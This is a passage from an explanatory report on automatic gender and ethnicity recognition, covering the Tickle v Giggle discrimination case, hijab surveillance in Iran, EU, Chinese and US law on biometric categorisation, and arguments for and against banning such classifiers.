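Giggle for Girls was an Australian app for women to talk, make friends and date, with about 20,000 users by September 2021. Its founder, Sall Grover, wanted to exclude everyone who was male at birth. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024) describes the app's two checks in detail.

A new user had to give a phone number and take a selfie. Software from Kairos then decided whether the face looked female. Users who passed got in at once, and the others saw a message asking them to try again. In the 2018 audit described earlier, Kairos's classifier had mislabelled 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

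Grover told the court that she had selected an accuracy level of 94%, so that the software would reject most men but not too many women with poor selfies. The 94% was probably a confidence threshold, since a customer can set a classifier's threshold but not its accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the software was right. According to Sprintlaw's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, a law firm's summary of the case, the accepted evidence was that Giggle had deliberately set the software to err on the side of letting people in.

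As a second check, Grover, her mother and a friend were supposed to look through new users' selfies and block any men the software had let in, though the judge thought Grover did nearly all of this herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. If 1,000 men tried to join in a day and the software wrongly admitted 6% of them, Grover would have had to find 60 men among all the women it had admitted.

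The design made it hard for Giggle to notice when the software wrongly rejected a woman, because Giggle wasn't notified of rejections. A rejected woman could send an email, and Grover said she would then look at the selfie herself. But she also said Giggle sometimes received hundreds or even thousands of emails from "males", which it routinely deleted or left unread. A woman's complaint could easily have been among them.

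### How Roxanne Tickle lost her access

Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her as female. She joined Giggle in February 2021, and the software accepted her selfie. In September or early October, she found she could still read other people's posts but could no longer post or see the comments.

Grover did not remember removing Tickle. The judge concluded that Grover had probably worked through a backlog of selfies, taken Tickle for a man and blocked her. When Tickle wrote to ask about the problem, Grover replied that she would "personally look into it" and asked for her phone number. Tickle sent it, and later tried to call. Grover then looked up the selfie that went with the number, told her father that a man had called her, and blocked the number on his advice. Tickle never got her access back, and she complained to the Australian Human Rights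 Commission that December.

Grover closed the app in August 2022, after what she described as a flood of male users and one-star reviews. She said it would reopen only if it could lawfully exclude everyone she considered male.

### From indirect to direct discrimination

In August 2024 Justice Bromwich ruled that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cisgender women (women recorded as female at birth) in their photographs, which disadvantaged transgender women. He awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars.

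Bromwich rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. Grover had written in a 2020 blog post that Giggle did not admit transgender women, but nobody had questioned her in court about whether the company applied this policy. Bromwich also found too little evidence about why Grover had not readmitted Tickle.

Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026 three judges dismissed Giggle's appeal and found that excluding Tickle and refusing to readmit her were both direct discrimination. They doubled the compensation to 20,000 dollars, including 8,000 for aggravating conduct. The Federal Court of Australia's summary, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), explains that "gender identity" in the Sex Discrimination Act includes a person's gender-related appearance. Grover had excluded Tickle because of how she looked in her selfie, so Tickle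 did not have to prove that Grover knew she was transgender.

Giggle wanted the judges to compare Tickle with a cisgender man, whom it would also have refused, so that she would have been treated no worse. The judges instead compared her with a cisgender woman, whom Giggle would have admitted. They said that comparing her with a cisgender man would "in effect, re-enact that discrimination", according to the *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) by Equality Australia, a campaign group that took part in the case.

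Giggle also argued that the app was a "special measure", which the law allows for achieving equality between women and men. The judges replied that such a measure doesn't permit discrimination on other grounds, such as gender identity. Equality Australia notes that Giggle's reading would also let a women-only service exclude lesbians. The judges did not decide whether the app promoted equality between women and men. Giggle had not relied on any of the Act's other exemptions, so the ruling doesn't settle whether those exemptions would protect other women-only services.

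Giggle then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, for permission to appeal. In the High Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), six judges refused permission on 10 September 2026, saying that they saw no reason to doubt the lower court's reading of the rule on special measures. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) criticises that reading as deeply flawed and points out that the lower court itself acknowledged it was not the most natural one. The May 2026 ruling stands, but the same article notes that a refusal of this kind sets no precedent, so the High Court could still consider the meaning of "sex" in another case.

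### What the courts held about the software

The courts ruled on what Giggle and Grover did after Tickle had passed the software's check, and did not find that the software itself had discriminated against her. Justice Bromwich based her legal status on her birth certificate and on how earlier cases had interpreted "sex". He took the software's answer to show only that she had got past the filter, not that she was a woman. The appeal ruling doesn't prohibit apps from using automatic gender recognition.

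A company could probably not defend itself by saying that a program had rejected a user, because the judges no longer required proof that anyone knew Tickle was transgender. If Kairos's software had rejected her because her face looked male, Giggle would still have excluded her because of her appearance. No court has yet applied the ruling to an automated rejection.

At Giggle, the exclusion resulted from a person checking the program's decision, a step companies often add to prevent mistakes. The law firm Sparke Helmore argues in *Not a giggling matter* that the case shows reviewers need clear guidance on the law and on company policy. Such guidance would not have helped at Giggle, because its policy was to exclude transgender women. A more careful reviewer who followed that policy would have excluded more of them.

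Whether a wrong label caused the harm depends on what the label means. Under Australian law Tickle is a woman, so the software classified her correctly and Grover did not. Grover considers sex at birth decisive, and by that definition the software was wrong and she was right. Software that recognised sex at birth perfectly would have turned Tickle away at the start, and she would have been treated worse because of a label that was correct by Giggle's definition. Tickle had taken the selfie herself in order to join, so consent to the recording was not at issue.

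The ruling may also matter to women who are not transgender. According to Equality Australia, the judges' reading of the law protects, for example, lesbians with a masculine appearance. Gender classifiers have mislabelled women with short hair more often than others, as earlier sections explained. If an app rejects a woman for this reason, she might have a claim.

### Cameras and the headscarf in Iran

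Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Software that enforces this rule from camera images must label a person as female and her hair as uncovered. To send her a warning or a fine, the authorities must then identify her, for example by matching her face to an identity photograph. A headscarf leaves the face visible, so face matching can work whether or not a woman wears one.

In March 2025, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent investigators set up after the 2022 protests, reported that the authorities had flown drones over public places in Tehran and southern Iran to check whether women were complying with hijab rules. The authorities had also reportedly installed face-recognition software at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran.

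In the method that the mission described in most detail, police officers and approved members of the public use an app called Nazer to report vehicles in which they have seen an uncovered woman, so no gender classifier is needed. They enter the place, time and number plate. The system alerts the police and texts the registered owner, who may lose the vehicle if the warnings continue. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

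In this system a person does the detecting, and the number plate identifies the car's owner, who may not be the woman in the car. If she has borrowed her brother's car, he gets the message. A more accurate gender classifier would not prevent this, because the error is in identification. Software could make detection easier, because a camera, unlike an informer, can watch a road all day. But the mission's findings are much stronger evidence that Iran monitors and identifies women than that it uses automatic gender recognition to do so.

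Most of the harm comes from correct labels. A woman whom the authorities correctly detect and identify may be fined or lose her car for how she dresses, under a rule that doesn't apply to men. Suppose that 1,000 uncovered women pass a camera, the software detects 800 of them, and face matching correctly identifies 600 of those. If both steps worked perfectly, the authorities could punish 400 more women. Wrong labels also do harm, for instance when the software mistakes a covered woman for an uncovered one.

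### Systems meant to protect women

Giggle's selfie check was a safety measure, and some of the app's users gave evidence about why female-only spaces matter to them. But the check has no measured benefit. Giggle did not track wrong rejections, and the case did not test whether women were safer on Giggle than on other apps.

Transport operators and police forces have announced camera systems intended to protect women. In 2023 Seoul Metro announced a trial at Sinseol-dong station of software that classifies people entering the women's toilets by gender and alerts staff if it detects a man. The year before, a man had murdered a female metro worker in the toilets of another station. In the Indian city of Lucknow, police announced in 2021 that they would install cameras that recognise distress in women's faces and alert the nearest officers. These announcements are not evidence that the systems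 prevented any attacks.

Software that alerts staff when a man enters a women's toilet can send mostly false alerts, because nearly everyone who comes in is a woman. Alerts for a small ethnic group have the same problem. Suppose that 2,000 people enter in a day, four of them men, and that the software detects all four but mislabels 1% of the women. It sends about 24 alerts, of which about 20 are for women. Some of the four men may be cleaners, or may have misread the sign. Staff who respond to every alert will mostly confront women, often the same ones. They may also get used to false alerts and respond more slowly to a real one.

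The harm from a false alert depends on what happens next. If an employee checks the screen and dismisses the alert, the woman may never find out, but a loudspeaker announcement telling her to leave humiliates her in public, and a locked door keeps her out. Staff who check the picture may also mistake transgender women for men, as Grover did when she overruled the software.

Such a system could still be worthwhile if it prevented even a few serious attacks. To find out, an operator could compare similar stations with and without it, counting assaults, hidden cameras found in the toilets and women whom staff wrongly stopped. An alarm button would be a useful comparison because it calls for help without labelling anyone.

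## What does the law allow and forbid?

European Union law bans most software that infers people's race from their faces or voices. It allows automatic gender recognition but requires the operator to tell people about it. China dropped a planned restriction on analysing ethnicity before its face-recognition rules took effect in June 2025. The United States has no federal law specifically on demographic classification. A few states restrict scans of faces and voices, and the federal government has used sanctions and export controls against Chinese companies involved in the surveillance of Uyghurs.

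### The five conditions of the European ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(g) contains the ban on biometric categorisation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into five conditions, and the ban applies only if a system meets all of them:

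1. Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. The aim is to infer one of a few listed characteristics: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

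Gender and age are not on the list, so the ban does not cover software that labels people only as male or female. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the article differently.

The ban covers both selling and using, so neither a camera maker nor the shop that switched the function on can escape responsibility by blaming the other. But the ban mostly applies only within the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that a company comes under the act as a provider when it places a system on the market or puts it into service in the EU. A European company that sold ethnicity recognition only to police forces outside the EU would probably not break the ban. The act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

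The definition of a biometric categorisation system excludes functions that are technically necessary for another commercial service. For example, a website that sells glasses may need to analyse a customer's face to show how a pair would look on it. The European Commission does not apply this exception to a system that guesses social-media users' political views from their photographs in order to send them advertisements, because advertising does not technically require such guesses.

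The definition also excludes sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as a scarf or a cross. A camera that only counted headscarves would fall outside the ban, even though its operator would learn something about the visitors' religion. Many classifiers use the face and clothes together, so it may be hard to tell which one a label came from.

Collecting only statistics can still count as individual categorisation. The European Commission's guidelines give software that counts people by age, gender or ethnicity as an example. Such software has to label each face before it can add it to a count. The guidelines do exempt software that categorises a whole group without looking at its members. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, treats counting people by these traits as outside the ban, but this seems to misread the guidelines.

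The condition about biometric data is easy to meet. EU data-protection law counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, but the AI Act has no such requirement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the broader definition is meant to cover systems that use faces, voices or gait without identifying anyone. The defence that a system never identifies people, which failed in Canada and Brazil, would therefore not help much in Europe either.

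The ban also applies regardless of accuracy, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its labels were often wrong or always right. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system "claims to be capable of deducing" a person's race from their voice.

### Does "race" include ethnicity?

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act mentions race but not ethnicity, whereas EU data-protection law protects data on "racial or ethnic origin". If the two words mean different things in the AI Act, it may allow software that labels people as Uyghur or Han, even though it bans software that labels them as black or white.

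The European Commission seems to treat race and ethnic origin separately in its May 2026 draft on which AI systems count as high-risk, meaning legal but subject to strict duties. The Commission writes that because the AI Act already bans inferring race, the characteristics that matter most for the high-risk category are ethnic origin, health and genetic data. One example is airport cameras that sort passengers into categories such as ethnic origin, to compile passenger profiles or support "targeted operational measures". The Commission classifies this system as high-risk, not banned.

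One argument for this reading is that the legislators knew the longer phrase "racial or ethnic origin" and chose the shorter one. But the ban would then, oddly, miss the best-documented abuse of the technology, which is the detection of an ethnic group. The distinction is also hard to apply to real software. Many classifiers mix races and ethnicities in one list, and a system that infers ethnicity from a face relies only on physical appearance, which is what people usually mean by race. EU law against discrimination also treats racial and ethnic origin together. For these reasons, a court might well extend the ban to ethnicity labels based on faces. The high-risk category would still cover other systems, such as those that infer a patient's illness from the way he or she walks.

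The draft may change. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

The European Commission states that the ban does not cover systems that categorise people by skin or eye colour. This makes sense for a dermatologist, but a shop could search its recordings for "dark skin" and find much the same people as by searching for "black". The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes about systems that avoid naming a sensitive trait but produce similar outcomes. The shop's purpose would probably decide the case, since the ban covers systems that categorise people in order to infer their race, but that purpose would be harder to prove than the presence of a "black" option in a search menu.

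### The exception for sorting datasets

The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". A developer may therefore label the faces in a training dataset by race to check that no group is missing, and researchers may measure error rates by group, as in the audits described earlier. The European Commission points out that the AI Act may require such labelling, because developers of high-risk systems have to look for bias in their data. Its examples of uses outside the ban also include sorting patients' pictures by skin colour to help diagnose cancer.

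The exception continues with the words "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". These words could be read as allowing the police to sort anyone by race. The European Commission reads them more narrowly, as allowing the police to label and filter datasets they have lawfully acquired. For example, it says officers investigating child abuse might filter seized pictures by the victims' age, gender, hair colour or scars. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, mentions only hair and eye colour.

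Even under the narrow reading, the police could claim the exception if they searched a day's recording from a street camera for people of one race, because the recording is arguably a dataset and they may have acquired it lawfully. A live alert for the same people would be illegal. However, another EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, forbids profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of race or ethnic origin. Whether a search discriminates depends on the reason for it, such as whether the police are looking for a suspect whom a witness has described or for everyone who belongs to a group.

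### What applies to gender recognition

Systems that the ban does not cover may still have to meet two sets of duties. The table shows when each part of the AI Act starts to apply, after the changes the EU made in July 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring race and the other listed characteristics | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | Any biometric categorisation, including by gender or age | 2 August 2026 |
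| High-risk duties | Categorisation by sensitive characteristics, if not banned | 2 December 2027 |

The operator has the duty to inform. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers everyone the system categorises, including children, and applies even if the operator analyses the recording later. The operator must inform people by the time they enter the camera's view. For an exhibition that sorts visitors by age, the Commission suggests a visible notice at every entrance. A sticker that only says where to ask for a privacy policy, as in the Canadian shopping centres, would probably not be enough.

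The AI Act itself does not require the operator to explain why it categorises people, and this rule does not require their consent. The police do not have to inform anyone if the law permits them to use the system to detect, prevent or investigate crimes. The European Commission stresses that a notice does not make an illegal system legal.

Developers of high-risk systems have heavier duties. They must assess risks, examine the training data, keep technical records, test accuracy and enable people to oversee the system. According to the draft guidelines, gender recognition does not normally count as high-risk, because gender is not among the sensitive characteristics in data-protection law. One of the draft's examples is software that infers customers' gender from how they type and uses it to choose advertisements.

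Gender recognition can become high-risk because of its purpose. The act lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use, so a screen that showed vacancies only to men could fall under it. The European Commission says that border cameras that estimate age and gender are not high-risk if they only sort travellers, but may be if officials use the labels to judge how dangerous someone is.

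The draft also mentions software that compares an asylum seeker's voice with other samples to find out which region they come from. Germany's asylum office uses such software. The European Commission says this is not identification and refers to the draft's sections on biometric categorisation and asylum. The high-risk list includes systems that help officials examine asylum applications or judge the reliability of evidence, so dialect recognition probably belongs there even if a dialect is not an ethnic origin.

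The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and the national bodies that are to check the systems were behind schedule. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). If the Commission's distinction between race and ethnic origin holds, an airport that sorts passengers by ethnic origin will have no high-risk duties until December 2027. It already has to inform passengers and comply with data-protection law.

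### Sensitive data and enforcement

For ethnicity labels, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may matter more in practice than the AI Act. Its Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Because the article names both, the question of whether race includes ethnicity doesn't arise. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's highest court decided, in a case about Meta, that Article 9 covers processing that allows such information to be revealed. The court added that the information need not be correct. A Spaniard whom software wrongly labels as Moroccan therefore has the same protection as a Moroccan labeled correctly.

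Gender is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Face images are also not sensitive biometric data if software analyses them only to guess gender, because the software does not identify anyone. The operator still needs a legal basis for processing ordinary personal data, for example consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people filmed.

Explicit consent can make it legal under the GDPR to infer someone's race, but the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict, since the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR. The European Commission says the AI Act's ban narrows what data-protection law would otherwise allow. This seems right, because consent lifts only the GDPR's ban. An app that asked its users for permission to label them by race would still break the AI Act.

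Developers need data about ethnicity to test whether their software works equally well for every group, but the GDPR makes such data hard to use. The new Article 4a, added by the amendment of July 2026, lets developers and operators of any AI system process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial faces, would not be enough. They must protect the data, delete them when the work is finished and not give other parties access. The ban on access could make it hard for outside auditors to repeat a company's test.

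Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one for biometric categorisation, so it is still unclear how strict the European rules are in practice. Regulators have begun to explain the newer duty to inform. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, for instance, has published guidance for operators, *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, which uses a system that sorts faces into age groups as its example.

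### The article that China dropped

In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on face recognition. Article 11 would have banned organisations and individuals from using the technology to analyse people's race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class. It had exceptions for national security, public security, emergencies and cases where the person gave separate consent.

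The final rules took effect on 1 June 2025 without this article. The regulator issued them together with the Ministry of Public Security, which had asked for "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" labels in a 2017 draft guideline. The rules define face recognition as technology that uses facial features to establish an individual's identity. A camera that labels a passer-by as Uyghur without establishing his identity arguably falls outside this definition, so even the rules' general duties may not apply to it. The rules also exempt research and the training of algorithms.

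The omission probably changed little for the police, who could have relied on the exception for public security. Article 11 would have mattered more for businesses. A landlord could not have used ethnicity recognition to screen applicants without their consent, and a website would have had trouble justifying a filter for videos that show Uyghurs, such as the one Alibaba offered.

Other Chinese laws still set some limits. The constitution forbids discrimination against any ethnic group. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, cameras in public places must serve public security, and operators may use the pictures for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. A shopping centre that wanted to count its customers by ethnicity would need their separate consent. These laws restrict shops more than the police, who placed most of the orders in the cases described earlier.

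### American laws on faces and voices

American states mostly regulate biometric data as a means of identification. The strictest law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes damages only once.

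It is unclear how far this law covers demographic classification. A gender classifier scans the face but need not be able to recognise anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the numbers Meta had calculated from the face of a man who did not use Facebook, because they could not identify him. An operator that kept only the label "female" could use the same argument. One that stored embeddings suitable for matching, like the 5 million lists in Canada, would have a weaker case.

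Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint or a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Washington's 2017 law covers only data that a company uses to identify a specific individual, so it doesn't cover systems that only classify people by traits such as ethnicity or gender.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars hotels, restaurants and theatres from turning people away because of their race, and bars employers from discriminating by race or sex. This applies whether a person or a program does the sorting, even if the program labels people correctly. People have less protection against indirect discrimination than before, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules against it. A woman who cannot enter a building because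 its software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women may still be able to sue, but can expect less help from the federal government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false advertising. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its software was free of gender and racial bias. The company had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it used pictures of only about 100,000 people and variations of those pictures.

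The FTC made its order against IntelliVision final in January 2025. The company may not misrepresent how accurate its software is, or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and it needs reliable tests to support such claims. Such orders normally last 20 years. The FTC can cancel them earlier, as it did in December 2025 with an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but it does not appear to have cancelled this one.

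The IntelliVision case was about identifying people, but the same rule would apply to a company that advertised a gender classifier as unbiased. The order does not require IntelliVision to make its software equally accurate for everyone. A company could comply by publishing its error rates, however unequal, or by saying nothing about them.

### Sanctions and export controls

The American government has been more explicit about ethnicity recognition abroad than at home. In December 2021 the Treasury banned Americans from investing in SenseTime, one of China's largest face-recognition companies. It said it did this because a subsidiary had developed programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It also cited the company's patent applications, though these are weak evidence that anyone could buy the product. A few days later the Treasury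 added eight more companies to the ban, including Megvii and CloudWalk, and accused CloudWalk of designing software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs.

This ban covers shares and similar securities. It does not freeze the companies' money or forbid anyone to buy their software. SenseTime delayed its Hong Kong share sale by some days, excluded American investors and went ahead before the end of the month.

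Export controls affect the products more directly. American companies need a licence to sell most goods and technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In October 2019 the department added Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and four other Chinese technology companies for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. It added Tiandy in 2022 and Uniview in 2024. The stated reasons are repression and high-technology surveillance in general, so a company that deleted its ethnicity function would not automatically come off the list. The government decides when to remove a company, and does not appear to have removed any of those named here.

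The controls do nothing about American companies that classify people by ethnicity in the United States.

### The United Nations and a complaint against suppliers

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination binds China, Russia, the United States and all members of the EU, and it expressly covers discrimination based on ethnic origin. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the convention published General Recommendation No. 36, on racial profiling by the police. The committee defines such profiling as relying "to any degree" on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin as the basis for investigating people or deciding whether they are involved in crime.

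If officers question someone because a camera's software has labelled him Uyghur, that fits this definition, even if the label is wrong. The committee also warns about using face recognition to track particular demographic groups, and notes that its accuracy can differ by colour, ethnicity and gender. It recommends that governments assess the effects on human rights before using such systems. The recommendation is an interpretation of the convention and not binding in itself, and the committee cannot force a government to stop using a camera.

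Victims can also try to hold the suppliers responsible. The World Uyghur Congress, an organisation of Uyghurs in exile, has brought a complaint against Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua. No court appears to have ruled on its substance.

The companies' own documents would probably help to show what they knew, because a "Uyghur alarm" in a test report and a guide that explains how to send the police a warning are hard to misunderstand. Connecting the product to a particular victim would be harder, because the police in Xinjiang chose many detainees from other data and there is little evidence of what officers did after an ethnicity alert. This difficulty would matter more if a court required proof that the software caused a detention than if it required only proof that the company knowingly helped the people responsible.

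### Three cases

Suppose a shopping centre wants its cameras to count visitors by ethnic group. In the EU, the ban applies if the labels are "black", "white" and "Asian", even if the cameras delete each picture immediately. If the labels are "Turkish" and "Kurdish", the Commission's draft suggests that the system may be high-risk rather than banned. The GDPR would still require explicit consent or another exception, and the centre can hardly get consent from everyone who walks past a camera. In China the centre would also need consent, though the police could probably run the same software without it. In most American states no law specifically forbids the count. In Illinois its legality would depend on whether the software's face scans can identify people.

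The second case is a screen that shows one advertisement to women and another to men. In the EU this is legal if the operator informs people before the camera films them and has a legal basis under the GDPR. EU rules on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services do not cover the content of advertising, so the screen may offer perfume to women and razors to men. But employment law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, so a screen that showed engineering jobs only to men would be a legal problem even if it always identified gender correctly. In the United States, employment law could also apply to job advertisements, and the biometric laws of Illinois and Texas might require consent to the scan.

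Whether a call centre may infer callers' accents depends largely on the reason. If the software needs the accent to transcribe the call correctly, the function may be a technically necessary part of another service, which the AI Act does not count as biometric categorisation. The Act bans using the accent to infer callers' race. If the company only wants to know which part of Germany callers come from, it probably just has to inform them and comply with the GDPR. China's face-recognition rules do not cover voices.

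In the United States, a letting agency that used such software to reject callers who speak African American English would risk breaking the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords to discriminate by race or national origin. But the rejected callers would have to prove what happened. The experiment around San Francisco revealed the pattern only because one man called the same landlords in three dialects.

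## Should these systems be improved, restricted or banned?

The case for a ban is strongest where software labels strangers and somebody acts on labels that those strangers never see. Better data and a chance to object could help people who use an app, but would do little for people on a street. The case for allowing some uses rests largely on research, because checking other software for bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group. Google and Microsoft have stopped selling gender labels for faces, but anyone can now get much the same labels from a free model.

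### The case for a ban

The best-known argument against automatic gender recognition is that gender is something people know about themselves, so software can only assign it. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 research papers that developed the technology or used it to test other methods. About 95% treated gender as having only two categories, 72% as unchanging, and 60% as physical. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a person their software had tagged as female was "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they didn't consider that the person might be transgender.

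Adding transgender people to the training data wouldn't meet this objection. Keyes accepts that developers have built systems with such data, but calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". The software also influences what gets built around it. An architect who relies on it to control toilet doors will probably plan toilets only for men and women. GATE, a trans rights organisation, likewise objects in its *Submission Gender Equality the Digital Space and the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that two labels leave no room for how people define their own gender.

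The best reply to the charge that gender recognition software measures the wrong thing is that operators can call the label "perceived gender". The label then describes how a person looks, not their identity. That is enough for a shop that wants to know roughly whether its new window display attracts men, and strangers routinely guess each other's gender in the same way. However, the software still labels people without asking them.

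People also often get someone's gender wrong. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites a survey in which 59% of non-binary respondents said that others got their gender wrong every day. But a customer can correct a shop assistant, who may apologise and remember, while she has no chance to correct a camera over the door.

Keyes also doubts that most operators need a gender label. An advertiser who wants to sell cars can look for people interested in cars instead of using "male" as a stand-in. Keyes questions why several of the papers proposed counting the women who enter a shop but none proposed counting the men, since men shop too.

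### Would a working classifier be worse?

In 2021 the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners petitioned the European Union to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. They gave two kinds of examples. In the first, the software gets a traveller's gender wrong, and she has to explain at the airport why the result doesn't match her passport. In the second, a repressive government searches security recordings or social media for people it assumes to be gay or transgender, and arrests them.

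These examples are compatible, even though the petition also says that the technology can never recognise gender or sexuality, because police who arrest people on a guess do harm whether the guess is right or wrong. In *Computers are binary, people are not*, an article for the same campaign, Leufer argues that much of the discrimination would remain even if the technology were more accurate. The second example is the better basis for a ban, because the first becomes weaker as the software improves.

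The argument that these systems aid persecution is mainly about cost. St Petersburg paid about $54 per camera for its ethnicity recognition licence. Doing the same work with people on 8,000 cameras, day and night, would have required about 33,600 full-time observers watching one camera each, or 3,360 watching ten each. Some of them might have refused or talked to journalists.

European regulators went further than the petition. Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021) reports that the EU's privacy authorities recommended banning systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. The law that followed left gender out, as the previous section explained. Global Voices' *Built for all?* (2025) calls for a strict prohibition on gender detection, and also for training data that better reflect queer people's lives.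 Both demands can be met if the better data are used to train other kinds of software.

A persecuting government is unlikely to obey a European ban, and it may not need the software. The police in Xinjiang could read people's ethnicity on their identity cards. Access Now hoped that a ban would also stop exports, but Chinese and Russian companies have developed their own classifiers. A ban is probably more useful against a future persecuting government at home. If a city's cameras already label everyone by ethnicity for some harmless purpose, a later government only has to change who receives the labels. Without such a system, that government would first have to buy the software and overcome any objections.

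### Is it a new physiognomy?

Physiognomy is the supposed art of judging a person's character from the face. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, trace it from ancient Greece through the criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who thought people could recognise criminals by their features, to the Nazis, whose officials measured noses and skulls to sort people by race. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that machine learning is reviving such ideas, and *Facing Identity* (2024) connects them to software that infers race and gender.

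In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) define physiognomic AI as software that infers things about people from their bodies or behaviour, including character, abilities and "protected class status", which covers race and sex. They want American lawmakers to declare it unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise, they argue, regulators would have to disprove the claims product by product, and each case would help make the idea look respectable.

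There are partial precedents for restricting or banning these systems. Azusa, California, has an ordinance against charging money for phrenology, which judges the mind from the shape of the skull. In 2020, members of Washington State's House of Representatives proposed a ban on using software in hotels, theatres and other places open to the public to infer people's protected class.

The comparison with phrenology only partly fits gender and ethnicity labels. Phrenologists were wrong about the connection between skulls and minds, but a face does contain a good deal of information about sex and, for some groups, about how people describe their own ethnicity. Stark and Hutson answer the argument that more data would help by saying that nobody can reliably judge "character and capabilities" from appearance. That is true, but a system that only counts women makes no such judgement.

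The criticism is much stronger when the label is used to draw a second conclusion, as in Dahua's police category for Uyghurs with supposed terrorist leanings. The software, or whoever set the criteria, infers ethnicity from a face and then treats that ethnicity as grounds for suspicion. The suspicion would be unjustified even if the label were always right.

One could therefore ban the second step and regulate the first. Stark and Hutson reject this kind of compromise because rules about consent or human review shift the debate from whether to use such software to how to use it. Their objection is persuasive for a police alert, whose only purpose is to treat a group differently, but less so for a hospital that sorts pictures by skin colour to check that it detects skin cancer equally well in everyone.

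### Can developers fix the errors?

People who prefer improving the technology to banning it can cite Microsoft, which greatly reduced its errors for darker-skinned women after an audit. If the problem is unequal errors, a ban seems excessive because developers can reduce them.

However, developers can balance their data only for differences they have thought of. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) tested gender classifiers on artificial faces and found more errors on less attractive ones, especially those of non-white women. A developer who had checked only gender and skin colour would have missed this. Artificial faces may exaggerate the effect, so it would be worth repeating the test with photographs.

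Suppose a developer wants 50 test faces for every combination of two genders, six skin types, eight age bands, two hair lengths and three levels of attractiveness. That makes 576 combinations and 28,800 faces, about a quarter of the size of FairFace. The harder problems are that somebody has to label all these traits, and that the next difference in error rates may depend on a trait that isn't on the list.

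Letting software label a person's gender "unclear" can replace wrong labels with another burden. Suppose a women's gym uses software that labels 2% of light-skinned women and 15% of dark-skinned women "unclear", and staff ask those women for identification. Dark-skinned women would have to prove who they are more than seven times as often as light-skinned women, even though the software never labels any of them a man.

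### Letting people correct the label

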